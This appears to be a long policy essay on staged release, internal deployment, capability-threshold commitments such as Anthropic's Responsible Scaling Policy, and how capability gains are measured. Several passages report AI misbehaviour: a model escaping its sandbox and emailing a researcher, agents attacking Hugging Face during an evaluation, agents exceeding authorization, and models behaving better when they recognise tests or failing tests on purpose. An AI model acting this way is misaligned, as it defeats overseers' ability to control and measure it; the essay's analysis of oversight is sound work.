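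Most of this benefit comes from the middle stages, and developers skipped some of them in 2026. Google went from a small set of testers and partners to paying customers worldwide in two weeks. Anthropic went from about 50 organisations to general access, although large partners such as Microsoft may have let many employees use Mythos. A developer worried about rare harms to ordinary users would do better to give access to a random 1% of its customers, then 10%, than to spend longer testing with a few experts.

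Who is in the group also matters. Security engineers who want to repair their own software won't show a developer how a fraudster would use the model or how a lonely teenager would respond to it. Developers therefore pay experts to act as attackers during testing. These experts can show that an attack is possible, but not how many people will attempt it.

Expanding access gradually helps much less if a single user could cause a mass-casualty attack. It can still allow time to test the model and build defences, but the absence of incidents among a limited number of users is very weak evidence that the risk is low.

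### Who gets in first

Big Technology asks who benefits when a few companies that already dominate their industry get the most capable models first. Mint points out that Anthropic would also benefit from Project Glasswing, since it planned to charge participants five times the price of its earlier Opus model after the free period.

How much this unfairness matters depends on what the early users do with their access. When Apple or the Linux Foundation repairs a flaw in an operating system, everyone who installs the update is safer, including people who will never use Mythos. A bank that repairs its internal software mostly protects itself and its customers, and a smaller bank outside the programme stays vulnerable. A developer could reduce the unfairness by choosing partners whose repairs would protect the most people, and by requiring them to share what they learn about common software.

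The case for giving insiders early access is weaker when the model is also useful outside security. Mythos was a general model, so a partner could in principle gain an advantage in ordinary programming as well as in security. Restricting partners to defensive work would limit that advantage, but only if the developer checked how they used the model.

After the first stage, Google gave access to paying customers. They are easier to trace than anonymous users, but a subscription isn't evidence of good intentions. In April, thezvi warned that giving Mythos to anyone with a credit card would cause chaos. By October, Google was offering Argon on roughly those terms, so its filters and monitoring had to provide much of the protection.

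Vetting also doesn't guarantee that access stays within the chosen group. If each of 50 partners has an independent 1% chance of letting an outsider in, the chance that at least one does so is about 40%. Adding partners to make access fairer increases that risk. Tech Trenches claims that an unauthorised group gained access to Mythos on the day Anthropic announced it. Even if that is wrong, a contract like Google's can penalise a partner for sharing access but can't prevent theft.

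The head start is limited in any case. Constantin reports that in October, Anthropic said the Chinese model GLM-5.3 nearly matched Mythos at exploiting software flaws. GLM-5.3 has published weights, so nobody can withdraw it. Project Glasswing was announced in April, so defenders had at most six months before a comparable tool was available for download. That is enough time to repair many important programs, but probably not the old equipment in hospitals and factories that nobody updates.

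### The least examined stage

Companies usually begin with internal use because they trust their employees more than strangers. This is a sensible precaution against misuse, since employees are unlikely to be terrorists. It is less suited to the risk that the model will act against its instructions, because agents running inside the company may be able to access the source code, the computing clusters and the experiments that will shape the next model. For this risk, internal use can be more dangerous than letting a customer use the model just for help with a spreadsheet.

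*AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025), by Charlotte Stix and colleagues, mostly at the safety organisation Apollo Research, describes two dangers of this stage. A misaligned model that automates research could pass its faults on to its successors without anyone noticing, and a company could gain great power from systems that the public doesn't know about. Stix and colleagues recommend that companies apply their safety rules before internal use as well as before release, and limit which employees and agents can use a model and for what purposes.

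When Google announced Argon, it said that thousands of its employees were already using the model, according to Voice of Sikkim. A team of Argon agents had found ways to free more than 300 tebibytes of memory across Google's data centres, and others were translating large bodies of code into another programming language. People and automated tests review those translations before Google uses them. This work is useful, and it also shows that a model may affect much of a company's infrastructure before most outsiders can try it.

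Incidents have also occurred at this stage. Big Technology describes one, documented by Anthropic, in which Mythos escaped from its sandbox, an isolated environment for running software. The researcher in charge learned of the escape from an unexpected email sent by the model. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face during an evaluation. Delaying public release would not have prevented either incident, because both happened before any release.

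The fault that led OpenAI to cancel GPT-6.1 Astra raises the same issue. If an agent doesn't reliably stay within its authorization, OpenAI's engineers need protection from it as much as customers do. Better monitoring may make internal use acceptable when public release is not, but the developer should have to show that the monitoring is good enough.

This stage is lightly regulated. California's SB 53, passed in 2025, requires large developers to send the state summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use, but not to obtain permission. Thezvi's *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* reports that Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode AI has criticised Anthropic for adopting a compliance framework that he says contains no binding provisions on internal deployment. Anthropic also has internal controls under its separate Responsible Scaling Policy, but Calvin's criticism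 implies that it could weaken many of them without breaking the compliance framework.

Anthropic has since applied staging within the company. In a passage Johnson quotes, Amodei wrote that Anthropic had delayed full internal deployment of one frontier model and limited its use while staff continued testing and strengthened monitoring. Other developers could do the same by letting a new model work first in an isolated environment, then with one team, then across the company, and only then on training its successor. Each step would need its own test, because a model that behaves well when it can only read code may behave differently when it can also edit code.

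Outsiders could check those tests only if they had enough access. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, thezvi thinks the companies have not given embedded evaluators all the employee-like access the companies had promised, partly to protect their intellectual property. Protecting intellectual property is a legitimate concern, but it is strongest for internal models, which the public knows least about.

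Amodei now wants the law to cover this stage. Under the proposal, which Mathur describes in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January*, companies would have to assess alignment, monitoring and security before they train a frontier model or use it internally, and regulators could block internal use if they judged the risk unacceptable. Deciding when internal use begins is difficult. A developer saves many versions of a model during training, and a full review of each would halt research. A workable rule might require a review before any version can change the company's code or run experiments without a person approving each action.

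## Commitments tied to capability thresholds

If a developer decides how to handle a dangerous ability only after finding it, the decision will often come a few weeks before a planned launch. Since 2023, several companies have tried to make part of that decision earlier by publishing commitments that pair each capability threshold with the safeguards a model needs once it crosses it.

### The conditional form

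Holden Karnofsky, who now works at Anthropic, set out the idea in *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (2024). If a model has capability X, its developer must have safeguards Y in place, and must delay deployment or further development until it does. In one of his examples, a model could guide a novice through building a weapon of mass destruction, so its developer would have to make sure that ordinary customers couldn't easily get that help.

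The best-known alternative in 2023 was a pause of fixed length, which that year's open letter said should last at least six months. A six-month pause would end four months too soon if the necessary safeguards took ten months to build, and would last four months longer than needed if they took two. A conditional commitment holds a model back until the safeguards are ready. It places little burden on developers if the capability that triggers it never appears, and those that start work on safeguards early have a shorter wait.

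The conditional form also made agreement easier. METR, then called ARC Evals, argued in 2023 that conditional commitments could appeal both to people who wanted a moratorium and to people who thought it was too early to worry, because the second group did not expect any model to reach the thresholds soon. Karnofsky wrote that year that he would pause AI worldwide if it were up to him, but he supported conditional commitments as a compromise with people who disagreed.

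Many people who want a firmer stop think this compromise is wrong to let development continue by default. The Future of Life Institute's 2025 *Statement on Superintelligence* calls for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is strong public support and broad scientific consensus that it can be done safely. A conditional commitment stops work only if someone detects the dangerous ability, so a developer can continue if a test misses it. The ban would not depend on detection, because work could not begin until someone had shown that it was safe.

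This is a good reply when we might not recover from the first mistake. But such a ban needs an achievable condition for lifting it. Unless someone specifies what evidence would create a consensus, a determined minority of scientists could keep the ban in place forever, and the public would avoid the risks but also lose the benefits.

### Capability thresholds and risk thresholds

A capability threshold concerns what a model can do. A risk threshold sets a maximum probability for a harm of a given severity, so whether a model exceeds it also depends on how many people would misuse the model and how well the safeguards work. Suppose that people who try to make a biological weapon succeed in 1 attempt in 10,000 without the model and in 5 in 10,000 with it. Suppose also that the developer's risk threshold allows at most 0.02 additional attacks a year, or one every 50 years.

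| Attempts a year | Share the filters stop | Additional attacks a year |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 200 | None | 0.08 |
| 200 | 90% | 0.008 |
| 1,000 | None | 0.4 |
| 1,000 | 90% | 0.04 |

In this invented example, the model's ability is the same in every row, but only the second row is within the limit. With the filters on, the decision depends on whether 200 or 1,000 people a year would try, which nobody knows.

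Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024), in *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, consider risk thresholds more principled than capability thresholds, because they directly address how much harm is too much. But they also consider them much harder to apply reliably. They recommend that a developer first choose risk thresholds, use them to help set its capability thresholds, and then rely mainly on the capability thresholds when making decisions about a model, with risk estimates informing those decisions but not determining them.

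In the example, with 200 attempts a year and a limit of 0.02, each attempt's chance of success can rise by at most 1 in 10,000. The developer could therefore set its capability threshold at the point where a model doubles a novice's chance of success, and require filters from that point on. Koessler and colleagues would use risk estimates more directly as the estimates become more reliable. They also think regulators are ultimately better placed than companies to decide how much risk is acceptable.

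Their advice seems right for now, because a developer that relied on the final number could turn a failure into a pass by changing its guess about how many people would try. But the capability threshold depends on the same guess, so the developer should publish that guess.

### Anthropic's policy since 2023

Anthropic published its first Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023. It assigned models to AI Safety Levels (ASLs), loosely based on the safety levels of laboratories that handle dangerous germs. Under the policy, the company would pause training if its models were about to outgrow the safeguards it could provide. *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) calls this "a public commitment not to train or deploy" models capable of catastrophic harm without adequate protection.

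According to the changelog in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), the October 2024 revision kept the duty not to train or deploy without adequate safeguards but made the testing rules more flexible. Anthropic dropped the requirements for a fixed share of computing power for elicitation and a fixed safety margin below each threshold. It also extended the interval between full tests from three months to six, because the shorter interval had led staff to test often instead of thoroughly.

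Anthropic made one requirement stricter in 2024. It had relied on tests specified in advance, but now required a positive argument that a model was far enough from each threshold. This shifted part of the burden of proof from those who thought a model was dangerous to those who wanted to go ahead.

In May 2025 Anthropic narrowed the security standard for ASL-3, the level meant for models that could help people with basic training make chemical or biological weapons. The standard no longer covered theft by sophisticated insiders. The company reasoned that such people were few, and that attackers were more likely to use prompts to get around a model's refusals than to steal it. It activated the ASL-3 safeguards for the first time later that month.

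Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026), which took effect on 24 February, was a complete rewrite. Anthropic now separates what it plans to do regardless of its competitors from what it recommends for the whole industry. The industry recommendations are much more demanding. For models that automate research, for example, they call for a strong argument that even a malicious employee with full access could not use the models to cause a catastrophe. Anthropic says of these recommendations that it "cannot commit to following them unilaterally".

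Anthropic sets out its own plans in a Frontier Safety Roadmap of public goals, which it grades itself on but does not treat as hard commitments. According to *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates*, in February 2026 the company set a goal, due by January 2027, of finding ways around its chemical and biological weapons filters at least as well as all the outsiders it rewards for doing so. It declared the goal completed on 6 October, after comparing an automated system with what the outsiders had found over nearly five months.

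The rewrite also introduced the risk reports, in which Anthropic has to explain whether a model's benefits justify its risks. The policy sets no numerical limit on risk. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee in charge of the policy, make the final decision. If a major part of their case is that other developers' models are dangerous anyway, they need explicit approval from the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body of outsiders that appoints directors to the board.

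Anthropic has amended the policy four times since February. Version 3.1 clarified that the company may pause even when no rule requires it. Version 3.2 let the trust request outside reviews and approve the reviewers, and version 3.3 revised the threshold for new kinds of chemical and biological weapons. Version 3.4 took effect on 8 July and seems to still be in force. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) found nothing newer than the August risk report on the company's policy page in mid-November.

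### What would now trigger a delay

Anthropic's remaining duties to delay apply only to "highly capable" models, those that cross its threshold for automated AI research. A company can cross it in two ways:

1. Its models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at no more than five times the cost.
2. AI progress has doubled in speed, or Anthropic expects it to, and automation is plausibly a substantial cause. The trend must also seem likely to lead to even faster progress.

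Doubling here means making two years' progress in one. If models normally improve by a factor of 9 in a year, counting both computing power and better algorithms, doubling would mean improving by a factor of 81 in a year. Anthropic compares the pace of progress with the pace it would expect without much help from AI, and with the fastest pace it has seen over at least three generations of models without such help.

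Version 3.4 narrowed the second route, which now requires progress as a whole to accelerate. If progress would have slowed to half its old pace without AI, and automated research kept it at the old pace, Anthropic would not count the threshold as crossed, even though automation had made progress twice as fast as it would otherwise have been.

Even for a highly capable model, a delay is compulsory in only two situations:

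| Situation | What Anthropic needs evidence of | When it may go ahead |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic is in the lead | Clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model | It has a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or it no longer believes it has a significant lead |
| Competitors are careful | Strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, now or soon, can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained | Its own measures reduce risk at least as much as theirs, as far as it can tell |

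If a competitor adopts a clearly better safeguard that Anthropic could copy at a similar cost, Anthropic must make a serious effort to match it, but does not have to delay anything. Otherwise the company promises only to "strongly consider" a pause.

These conditions don't cover the case that worries many people most, a close race in which some developers are careful and others are not. Neither duty applies there, because Anthropic has no clear lead and not all its competitors are careful. Suppose Anthropic has four competitors with such models and, for each one, a 70% chance of finding strong evidence that it is careful. If these chances are independent, Anthropic would have that evidence for all four only 24% of the time. Uncertainty therefore favours going ahead, since Anthropic has to delay only when it knows a good deal about its competitors.

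Under the 2023 policy, Anthropic could end a delay once the safeguards were ready. Now a delay may also end because a competitor has caught up, even if the safeguards have not improved.

According to Zinner, Anthropic disclosed on 10 November 2026, in the papers for its stock-market listing, that it had met the automated-research threshold. It based this on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models. The day before, it had published an assessment that its newest released model, Mythos 5.2, had not met the threshold, though it called this uncertain. The two statements are compatible because the assessment covered a single model, while the disclosure concerned the pace of the company's research.

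Some outsiders had already reached the same conclusion. METR's Ajeya Cotra, whom thezvi quotes, thought the threshold appeared to have been crossed when she read METR's assessment of Anthropic's research. Anthropic's wording lets the company act on a forecast before the faster progress appears in its benchmark results. However, as Zinner points out, METR could not publish some of the forecasts it had seen, and Anthropic has not disclosed how much acceleration it expects or when.

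Meeting the threshold does not seem to require a delay. In the same month, OpenAI released a model that met its own "High" threshold for AI self-improvement, so Anthropic could hardly have clear evidence that no competitor was close. It would also be hard to show that every competitor was careful. Anthropic does have to carry out the plans it made for this stage, which include doing ambitious security research, keeping comprehensive records of its AI development, and using other AI systems to search those records for suspicious behaviour. Anthropic told investors that it was still evaluating the implications.

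That month, Anthropic postponed training its next model by at least six weeks. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* quotes Amodei as saying the company did so "proactively", and not because of any incident. The decision shows Anthropic will sometimes accept a delay that nobody can force on it, but outsiders could not have predicted the postponement from the two situations in the policy.

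### The frameworks of other developers

OpenAI published its *Preparedness Framework* in December 2023 and revised it in April 2025. Google DeepMind has had a *Frontier Safety Framework* since 2024, and Meta published its *Frontier AI Framework* in February 2025. The table compares these frameworks with Anthropic's policy.

| Text | Trigger | Required response | Who decides | How the text can change |
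|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, July 2026 | A highly capable model, plus one of the two situations above | Delay development and deployment | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer | The board approves changes after consulting the trust |
| OpenAI, April 2025 | "High" or "Critical" ability in biology and chemistry, cybersecurity or AI self-improvement | High: safeguards before release. Critical: safeguards during development too | Company leaders, advised by an internal safety group; a board committee can overrule them | The same people decide, on the safety group's advice |
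| Google DeepMind, September 2025 | "Critical capability levels" for misuse, manipulation and automated AI research | A safety case before general release, and before some large-scale internal uses | Internal governance councils | The company revises it as it learns more |
| Meta, February 2025 | The model would significantly help someone carry out a catastrophic attack (High) or uniquely enable one (Critical) | High: no release. Critical: stop development | Senior managers, after an internal review | The company revises it as it learns more |

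Meta's triggers are closer to risk thresholds than the others, because they start from a harmful outcome and depend on whether the model would make it possible. They also contain the simplest duty to stop. But the word "uniquely" limits these triggers considerably, because a model does not uniquely enable an attack if a competitor's model already gives the same help.

Anthropic drew most of the criticism in 2026, but it was not the first developer to make its restraint depend on what others do. OpenAI reserved the right to relax its requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It would first have to confirm that the risks had changed, acknowledge the change publicly and conclude that relaxing the requirements would not meaningfully increase the overall risk. Google DeepMind warned that it might not follow its framework if others did not adopt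 similar measures.

OpenAI's framework had its most serious test in August 2026. The April 2025 version did not yet specify safeguards for Critical models, and OpenAI committed to halting further development of any such model until it had specified them. When Astra approached the Critical threshold for cybersecurity, OpenAI paused many Astra-related workloads until they could meet a stricter security standard, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training*. OpenAI also announced that it was rewriting the framework, much of which dated from 2023. Its new monitoring adds about 20% to computing costs, according to Constantin (2026) in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*.

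On 1 September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* classed the model as Critical, meaning that with the right tools it could find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. The company released the model with additional safeguards that month. The threshold slowed OpenAI down and led to better protection, as supporters of conditional commitments had hoped. But OpenAI was still working out the safeguards while a valuable model waited for them, which created pressure that a commitment made in advance should avoid.

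By November, OpenAI was describing its safeguards by stage as well as by threshold. Its *Managing frontier AI risk* lists isolated environments during research, alignment tests and close monitoring during internal use, and protection against misuse and misbehaviour after release.

### Did Anthropic break a promise?

Anthropic (2026) gave three reasons for abandoning the old structure in February:

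- Its tests often could not show whether a model had crossed a threshold. Anthropic applied the safeguards anyway, but its own doubt made it hard to persuade other companies and governments to act.
- Governments had moved slowly, and American politics had turned towards competitiveness and away from safety rules.
- One company could probably not meet the highest standards alone. The research organisation RAND had called its top level of security for model weights "currently not possible".

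Anthropic rejected the option of keeping the duty to pause but defining the higher safety levels so loosely that it would always comply. It said this would go against the spirit of the policy. It also argued that if careful developers stopped while others went on, the least careful would set the pace, although it conceded that this situation had not yet arisen.

Karnofsky defended the change in a personal capacity. He noted that Anthropic had always been able to revise the policy, and that earlier versions warned that it might drop key commitments if other developers did not make similar ones. He expected some people to be upset, and admitted that it had been easy to think Anthropic was binding itself not to change its commitments later.

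Some critics had got that impression from Anthropic itself. One recalled that in almost every conversation he had with its employees on the subject, they contrasted the policy with vaguer promises and told him to hold the company to it. He made an exception for Karnofsky, whose comments he had found clear and consistent. Williams and Freund, writing for the research organisation GovAI, also say the old policy contained a commitment to pause, and they call version 3.0 the most significant update so far.

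Anthropic complied with the letter of its policy, because it had kept the right to change it and announced the change openly. Letting people believe the policy was binding is harder to defend. A company that calls its policy a public commitment, and whose employees describe it as binding, bears some responsibility when others overlook its right to change it.

This does not settle whether version 3 is the better policy. If pausing alone would make the world less safe, Anthropic was right to stop promising to do so, but it should have been slower to take credit for the promise in 2023. Changing the policy before it required a pause was more honest than waiting until the last moment, but it also means nobody will know whether Anthropic would have kept its word.

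Amodei (2026) keeps a version of the old promise in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. He calls a pause in AI development "infeasible and undesirable", but writes that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that AI could not be built safely. This commitment is conditional but specifies no threshold. Thezvi doubts that Anthropic would recognise when the condition had been met, and sees no explanation of why Amodei thinks it would.

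### The value of a commitment its maker can change

Even if a company can amend a commitment, the commitment makes it more expensive for the company to do what it promised not to do. Suppose that weakening a commitment would cost a developer $2 billion in lost trust, staff and customers, and that each week of delay would cost it $250 million. The developer would keep the commitment if it expected a delay of up to eight weeks, and amend it if it expected a longer one. Such a commitment helps against ordinary impatience, but it is least reliable for the most serious faults, which may take the longest to repair.

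Even a weak commitment can change how a company works internally. Anthropic credits the old policy with pushing its staff to build the filters that ASL-3 required, and notes that OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar frameworks within months. The public goals in the roadmap are meant to have the same effect without the threat of a halt. That may work while the goals are achievable, as the filter-testing goal was, but if Anthropic misses one, it now faces some embarrassment instead of having to stop a model, as the old policy required when safeguards were missing.

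Forbidding all amendments would be a mistake. Anthropic's 2023 policy required stricter safeguards, called ASL-3, for a model that could copy itself and survive on its own. Anthropic later concluded that the level of ability it had first chosen did not justify those safeguards, and it replaced the automatic trigger with a closer examination. A company that could not correct such a threshold would work on the wrong danger, and other companies would be less willing to make commitments.

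A sensible test of a change to a commitment is whether it would have looked right to someone who did not know the commitment was about to bind. Several of Anthropic's changes look suspicious by this test. It excluded sophisticated insiders from its security standard in the month it first had to meet that standard, and it narrowed the automated-research threshold four months before declaring the threshold met. But the second case also counts in the company's favour, because it made that declaration even under the narrower definition, and did so just before its shares went on sale.

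Anthropic's board can approve a change and publish it on the day it takes effect. A notice period would make the policy much harder to weaken under pressure. If every loosening took effect six months after it was announced, a developer that expected to cross a threshold next month would have to comply for at least five months after crossing it. Changes that made the policy stricter could apply immediately. People would sometimes disagree about whether a change loosened or tightened the policy, as they might over version 3.4, so the company should let an outside body such as the trust decide.

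Laws help less than they could. California requires large developers to publish frameworks for managing catastrophic risk, but Anthropic complies through a separate framework, so its Responsible Scaling Policy remains voluntary. Thezvi concludes that a company can write one framework for the law and another that it intends to follow. He expects less careful developers to find such requirements easy to game.

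Amodei now wants a law that would give authorities part of the decision. Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026) describes his proposal that authorities be able to block the training or deployment of a model that fails the safety standard for its level of capability. The proposal keeps the conditional form of the 2023 commitments but has authorities enforce it instead of companies. Legislators could still amend the law, but a company could not change it by itself in the week before a launch.

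OpenAI has proposed something similar for the whole industry. Its *People must remain in control of the future*, published on 30 November, called for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. According to Free Press Journal's *ChatGPT Turns 4*, developers would have to show that they had sufficient safeguards before passing each of a series of shared thresholds. The first threshold would depend mainly on whether people can still monitor the models. Shared thresholds would remove the main excuse for amending a commitment, because a careful developer that kept its commitment would no longer fall behind a careless one.

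OpenAI would base the thresholds partly on perplexity, the pretraining score it began to publish in 2026. A score is harder to dispute than a judgment about whether a model "significantly" helps a novice. But the score leaves out what a model gains from later training, so a developer could make a model much more dangerous without crossing a perplexity threshold. This is a good reason to use the score only alongside other tests, as OpenAI proposes.

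## Measuring how large a capability increase is

A commitment tied to a capability threshold works only if someone can tell when a model has crossed it. Developers mostly rely on test scores, but a score only describes how a model did on particular tasks, with particular tools, when tested. Suppose a new model solves 60% of a set of hacking problems and its predecessor solved 40%. The additional problems may all involve attacks that ordinary defences stop, or they may include the one step that had kept amateurs from completing an attack. The percentages don't show which is true, and they may also be wrong.

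### Why a score can mislead

Elicitation means drawing out a model's full ability through prompts, tools or further training. If testers do it badly, the score is only a lower bound on that ability. In September 2026 the ARC Prize Foundation tested GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3, a set of interactive puzzles whose rules the player has to discover. The model scored 62.7% in the foundation's standard set-up and 99.9% in another that used OpenAI's own features for managing the model's context during a long task. Both set-ups used the same weights, so the first score alone would have understated the model's ability on the test by about 37 percentage points.

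Lower bounds on two models' capabilities don't give a lower bound on the gain between them. If testers gave the old model poor tools and the new one good tools, part of the apparent gain comes from the tools. If they have had a year to learn how to use the old model and a week with the new one, the gain will look too small. Outsiders may miss even more of what a model can do. Peter Wildeford, whom thezvi quotes, thinks AI companies can apply something like 10,000 times as much computing power to their models as the public can.

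A test also becomes uninformative once a model can do nearly all of it. METR estimates a model's 50% time horizon by fitting a curve to its successes and failures on tasks of different lengths. If few tasks are longer than the horizon, one or two lucky results can change the estimate by hours. Claude Mythos Preview reached this range in May, at about 16 hours, and *AI can do the work. Companies still aren't sure they trust it* notes METR's caution that measurements there are noisy. In June METR gave three values for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and did not consider them robust. Reporting three values is more honest than reporting one, but a rule that took effect at a certain horizon would have to specify which value counts.

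Harder tasks would help, but they are slow to make. If five experts each need 40 hours to complete a task, measuring how long it takes people requires 200 hours of skilled work.

Models may also recognise that they are being tested, a problem that grew with GPT-6.2 Astra. Pachocki expects models to become even more aware of both evaluation and training, according to Free Press Journal. Suppose two models would each break a rule in 10% of real tasks, but never when they recognise a test. If the older model recognises 50% of tests and the newer one 90%, testers will see violations in 5% of the older model's tests and 1% of the newer one's. The newer model will look five times as safe, although it would behave no better in real use.

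A model could hide a dangerous ability by failing tests on purpose. Testers can make this harder by training the model further on the task, and they can compare test results with records of real use. Neither method is certain to expose a model that hides its abilities well.

Long tasks are also expensive to run, so testers often run only a few. A model that fails all ten attempts at an attack could still have a true success rate of up to 26% at 95% confidence, because a model with that rate would fail ten times in a row about one time in twenty. Ruling out a rate above 1% at the same confidence takes about 300 attempts with no successes. Small samples also make it hard to compare models. An old model that succeeds in two of ten runs and a new one that succeeds in five may be equally capable, because two models that both succeed 35% of the time would differ by at least three successes in about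 a quarter of such comparisons.

A larger sample doesn't help if it contains the wrong people or tasks. In February, METR (2026) reported an experiment measuring how much AI speeds up programmers, with 10 developers from an earlier study and 47 new ones. Among the new developers, METR found a speedup of only 4%, with a confidence interval that included zero. But METR thinks the speedup could be much higher for the developers and tasks missing from the experiment, and it is changing the design.

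Results also go out of date quickly. Anthropic estimates, according to gentic.news, that the length of task models can handle now doubles every four months, down from seven. At that rate, today's best model can handle tasks about 1.7 times (2^(3/4)) as long as the best model could three months ago. With a doubling time of seven months, the factor would be about 1.3.

The public gets access to new models only after their developers do. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that Anthropic completed training runs for three unreleased models between July and October 2026. Someone who tested every Anthropic model on sale in October would not have tested any of these three.

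Weak elicitation, concealment and delay all lead testers to underestimate the best models, though tidy benchmark tasks can lead them to overestimate. For abilities like finding software flaws, where success is easy to check in the real world as well as on benchmarks, underestimation seems the greater danger. A developer that acts on a score somewhat below its threshold may be correcting for underestimation.

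### Index points, task length and money

A single test covers too narrow a range of difficulty to show whether progress is speeding up over several years. Epoch AI's index gets around this with a method that resembles the scoring of school exams. In a study of whether capabilities have accelerated, Epoch AI uses a standard form of this method, in which a model of ability *θ* solves a problem of difficulty *b* with probability

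*P* = 1/(1 + e^(−*a*(*θ* − *b*))).

Here *a* describes how sharply the problem separates weak models from strong ones. When *a* = 1, a model whose ability equals the difficulty succeeds half the time. Two more units of ability raise its success rate by 38 percentage points, to 88%, but the next two raise it by only 10, to 98%. Because equal gains in ability add fewer percentage points near the top of the scale, an estimate of *θ* can show progress that is easy to miss in a percentage score, as long as some of the tests are still hard.

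The result can also depend on which models one counts. Epoch AI prepared four versions of its data. One kept only models that beat every earlier release, and another kept the main numbered releases from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. If an acceleration appears in only one version, it may result from the choice of models.

An increase in the length of tasks a model can complete, measured by how long they take a person, is easier to understand than a rise in index points, which have no meaning outside the index. METR's earlier estimate that this length doubles every seven months implied growth of about 3.3 times a year. After METR added longer tasks and removed flawed ones in January, *METR Time Horizons* put the rate at ten times a year.

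Task length is also an imperfect measure because it depends heavily on how reliable the model has to be. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours* reports that in late 2025, Opus 4.5 set a record at a 50% success rate, with a horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes. At an 80% success rate, its horizon was 27 minutes, about the same as for older models, so someone who needed that reliability would have seen almost no progress.

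Steady progress on one scale can look like acceleration on another. If a model family gains 14 index points every year, and each 14 points multiplies task length by eight, the index rises in a straight line while task length grows exponentially. Progress has accelerated only if the index line gets steeper or the doubling time for task length gets shorter.

Some people look at revenue instead. It is useful evidence that models do valuable work, since customers pay for what models can do for them, but it is a poor measure of how quickly models improve. Todd (2026), in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, found that the revenue of frontier companies, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2 times in 2024, 4.7 times in 2025 and at an annual rate of 8 times in early 2026. But OpenAI's revenue had been growing three to four times a year and Anthropic's ten times. As Anthropic's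 share of the total increases, the total grows faster even if neither company does.

Two measures can disagree about the same model. Anthropic's risk report of August 2026 described an unreleased system called Model 2. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, thezvi notes that it was only 1.5 points ahead on Anthropic's version of the Epoch index, about a month of progress. But on a test of how well models can substitute for Anthropic's researchers, it scored 62.8%, against 54.8% for Mythos Preview and 50.3% for Mythos 5. Thezvi guesses that Anthropic deliberately left out some general skills because the model was meant for internal work. The index may be the better guide to what the public would do with Model 2, but a developer deciding whether to let it work on its successor should pay more attention to the research test.

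### How much faster is Anthropic's research?

Estimates of how much AI speeds up research range from less than 2x to 12x, largely because they measure different things. Anthropic reported in June that its engineers ship eight times as much code per quarter as they did from 2021 to 2025. But writing code is only part of research, so someone who spends 60% of the week on code and now does that part eight times as fast finishes the same work about 2.1 times as fast. Kwa (2026) applied several economic models to Anthropic's figure. Under every model, coding agents alone have more than doubled a researcher's output if the new code is as good and as concise as the old. Kwa adds that some colleagues at METR disagree.

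Anthropic's employees give much higher numbers. In informal polls, users of its best internal model said it made them about 12 times as productive, twice the gain they had reported with Mythos 5 a few months earlier. Infobae reports that METR treated this as very weak evidence because staff put little effort into their answers and one person's gain does not carry over to the whole company.

In METR's own survey on AI use, published in May (METR, 2026), participants said AI had made them three times as fast but had raised the value of their work by a factor of only 1.4 to 2. METR's staff reported the smallest gain in value, perhaps because they remembered earlier METR research in which people badly misjudged how much AI was helping them.

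How quickly the company's models improve is what matters for a decision about pacing, and METR's November study of Anthropic measured this more directly. Over 11 weeks, METR's researchers interviewed about 15 key employees and examined benchmark scores for unreleased models, records of computing power and efficiency, and forecasts for a future model. They found that Anthropic's version of the Epoch index had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval: 1.5 to 2.8).

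METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause this, and it thought causes other than AI had played a large part in late 2025. Employees said AI mostly assists human researchers and makes few fully autonomous contributions. This fits METR's criticism in May that Anthropic's safety argument overlooked how much research could speed up before full automation.

Anthropic's own statements had been less dramatic. In its September system card for Claude Opus 5.5 (the document that describes the model's tests and safeguards), the company found no sustained doubling. thezvi reports that the card estimated a speed-up of at least 1.5. The card for Haiku 5.5 gave 1.7. METR's figure was higher because it included newer models that Anthropic had not released.

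The September finding and METR's study seem to measure nearly the same thing, the pace at which Anthropic's models improve. But they include different models, and Anthropic asked whether the pace had doubled and stayed there, while METR estimated the pace. Since METR's interval extends well below 2, its study does not refute the September finding. The newer evidence does make a doubling more plausible, and Anthropic declared its threshold met in November, partly because of what it expected from future models.

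Progress at Anthropic can also speed up for reasons other than AI. If the pace is 1.9 times the old one and AI accounts for 80% of the increase, as METR roughly estimated, AI alone would have raised the pace to 1 + 0.8 × 0.9, or about 1.7 times the old one. Anthropic could therefore truthfully say that AI has not doubled its speed even if its speed has doubled. Despite this distinction, METR said that the public risk report of August "overall understates" the acceleration, according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*.

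The estimated speed-up of 1.9 depends as much on the period before October 2025 as on the year after it. If Anthropic's normal pace was 30% higher than in that earlier period, the speed-up falls to about 1.5. But *Die Entwicklung der KI schreitet immer schneller voran*, uncutnews.ch's German reprint of METR's summary, lists three reasons to think the estimate is too low: some growth rates have risen further recently, automating more research tasks could speed up progress again, and the index has sometimes understated growth in real-world effects.

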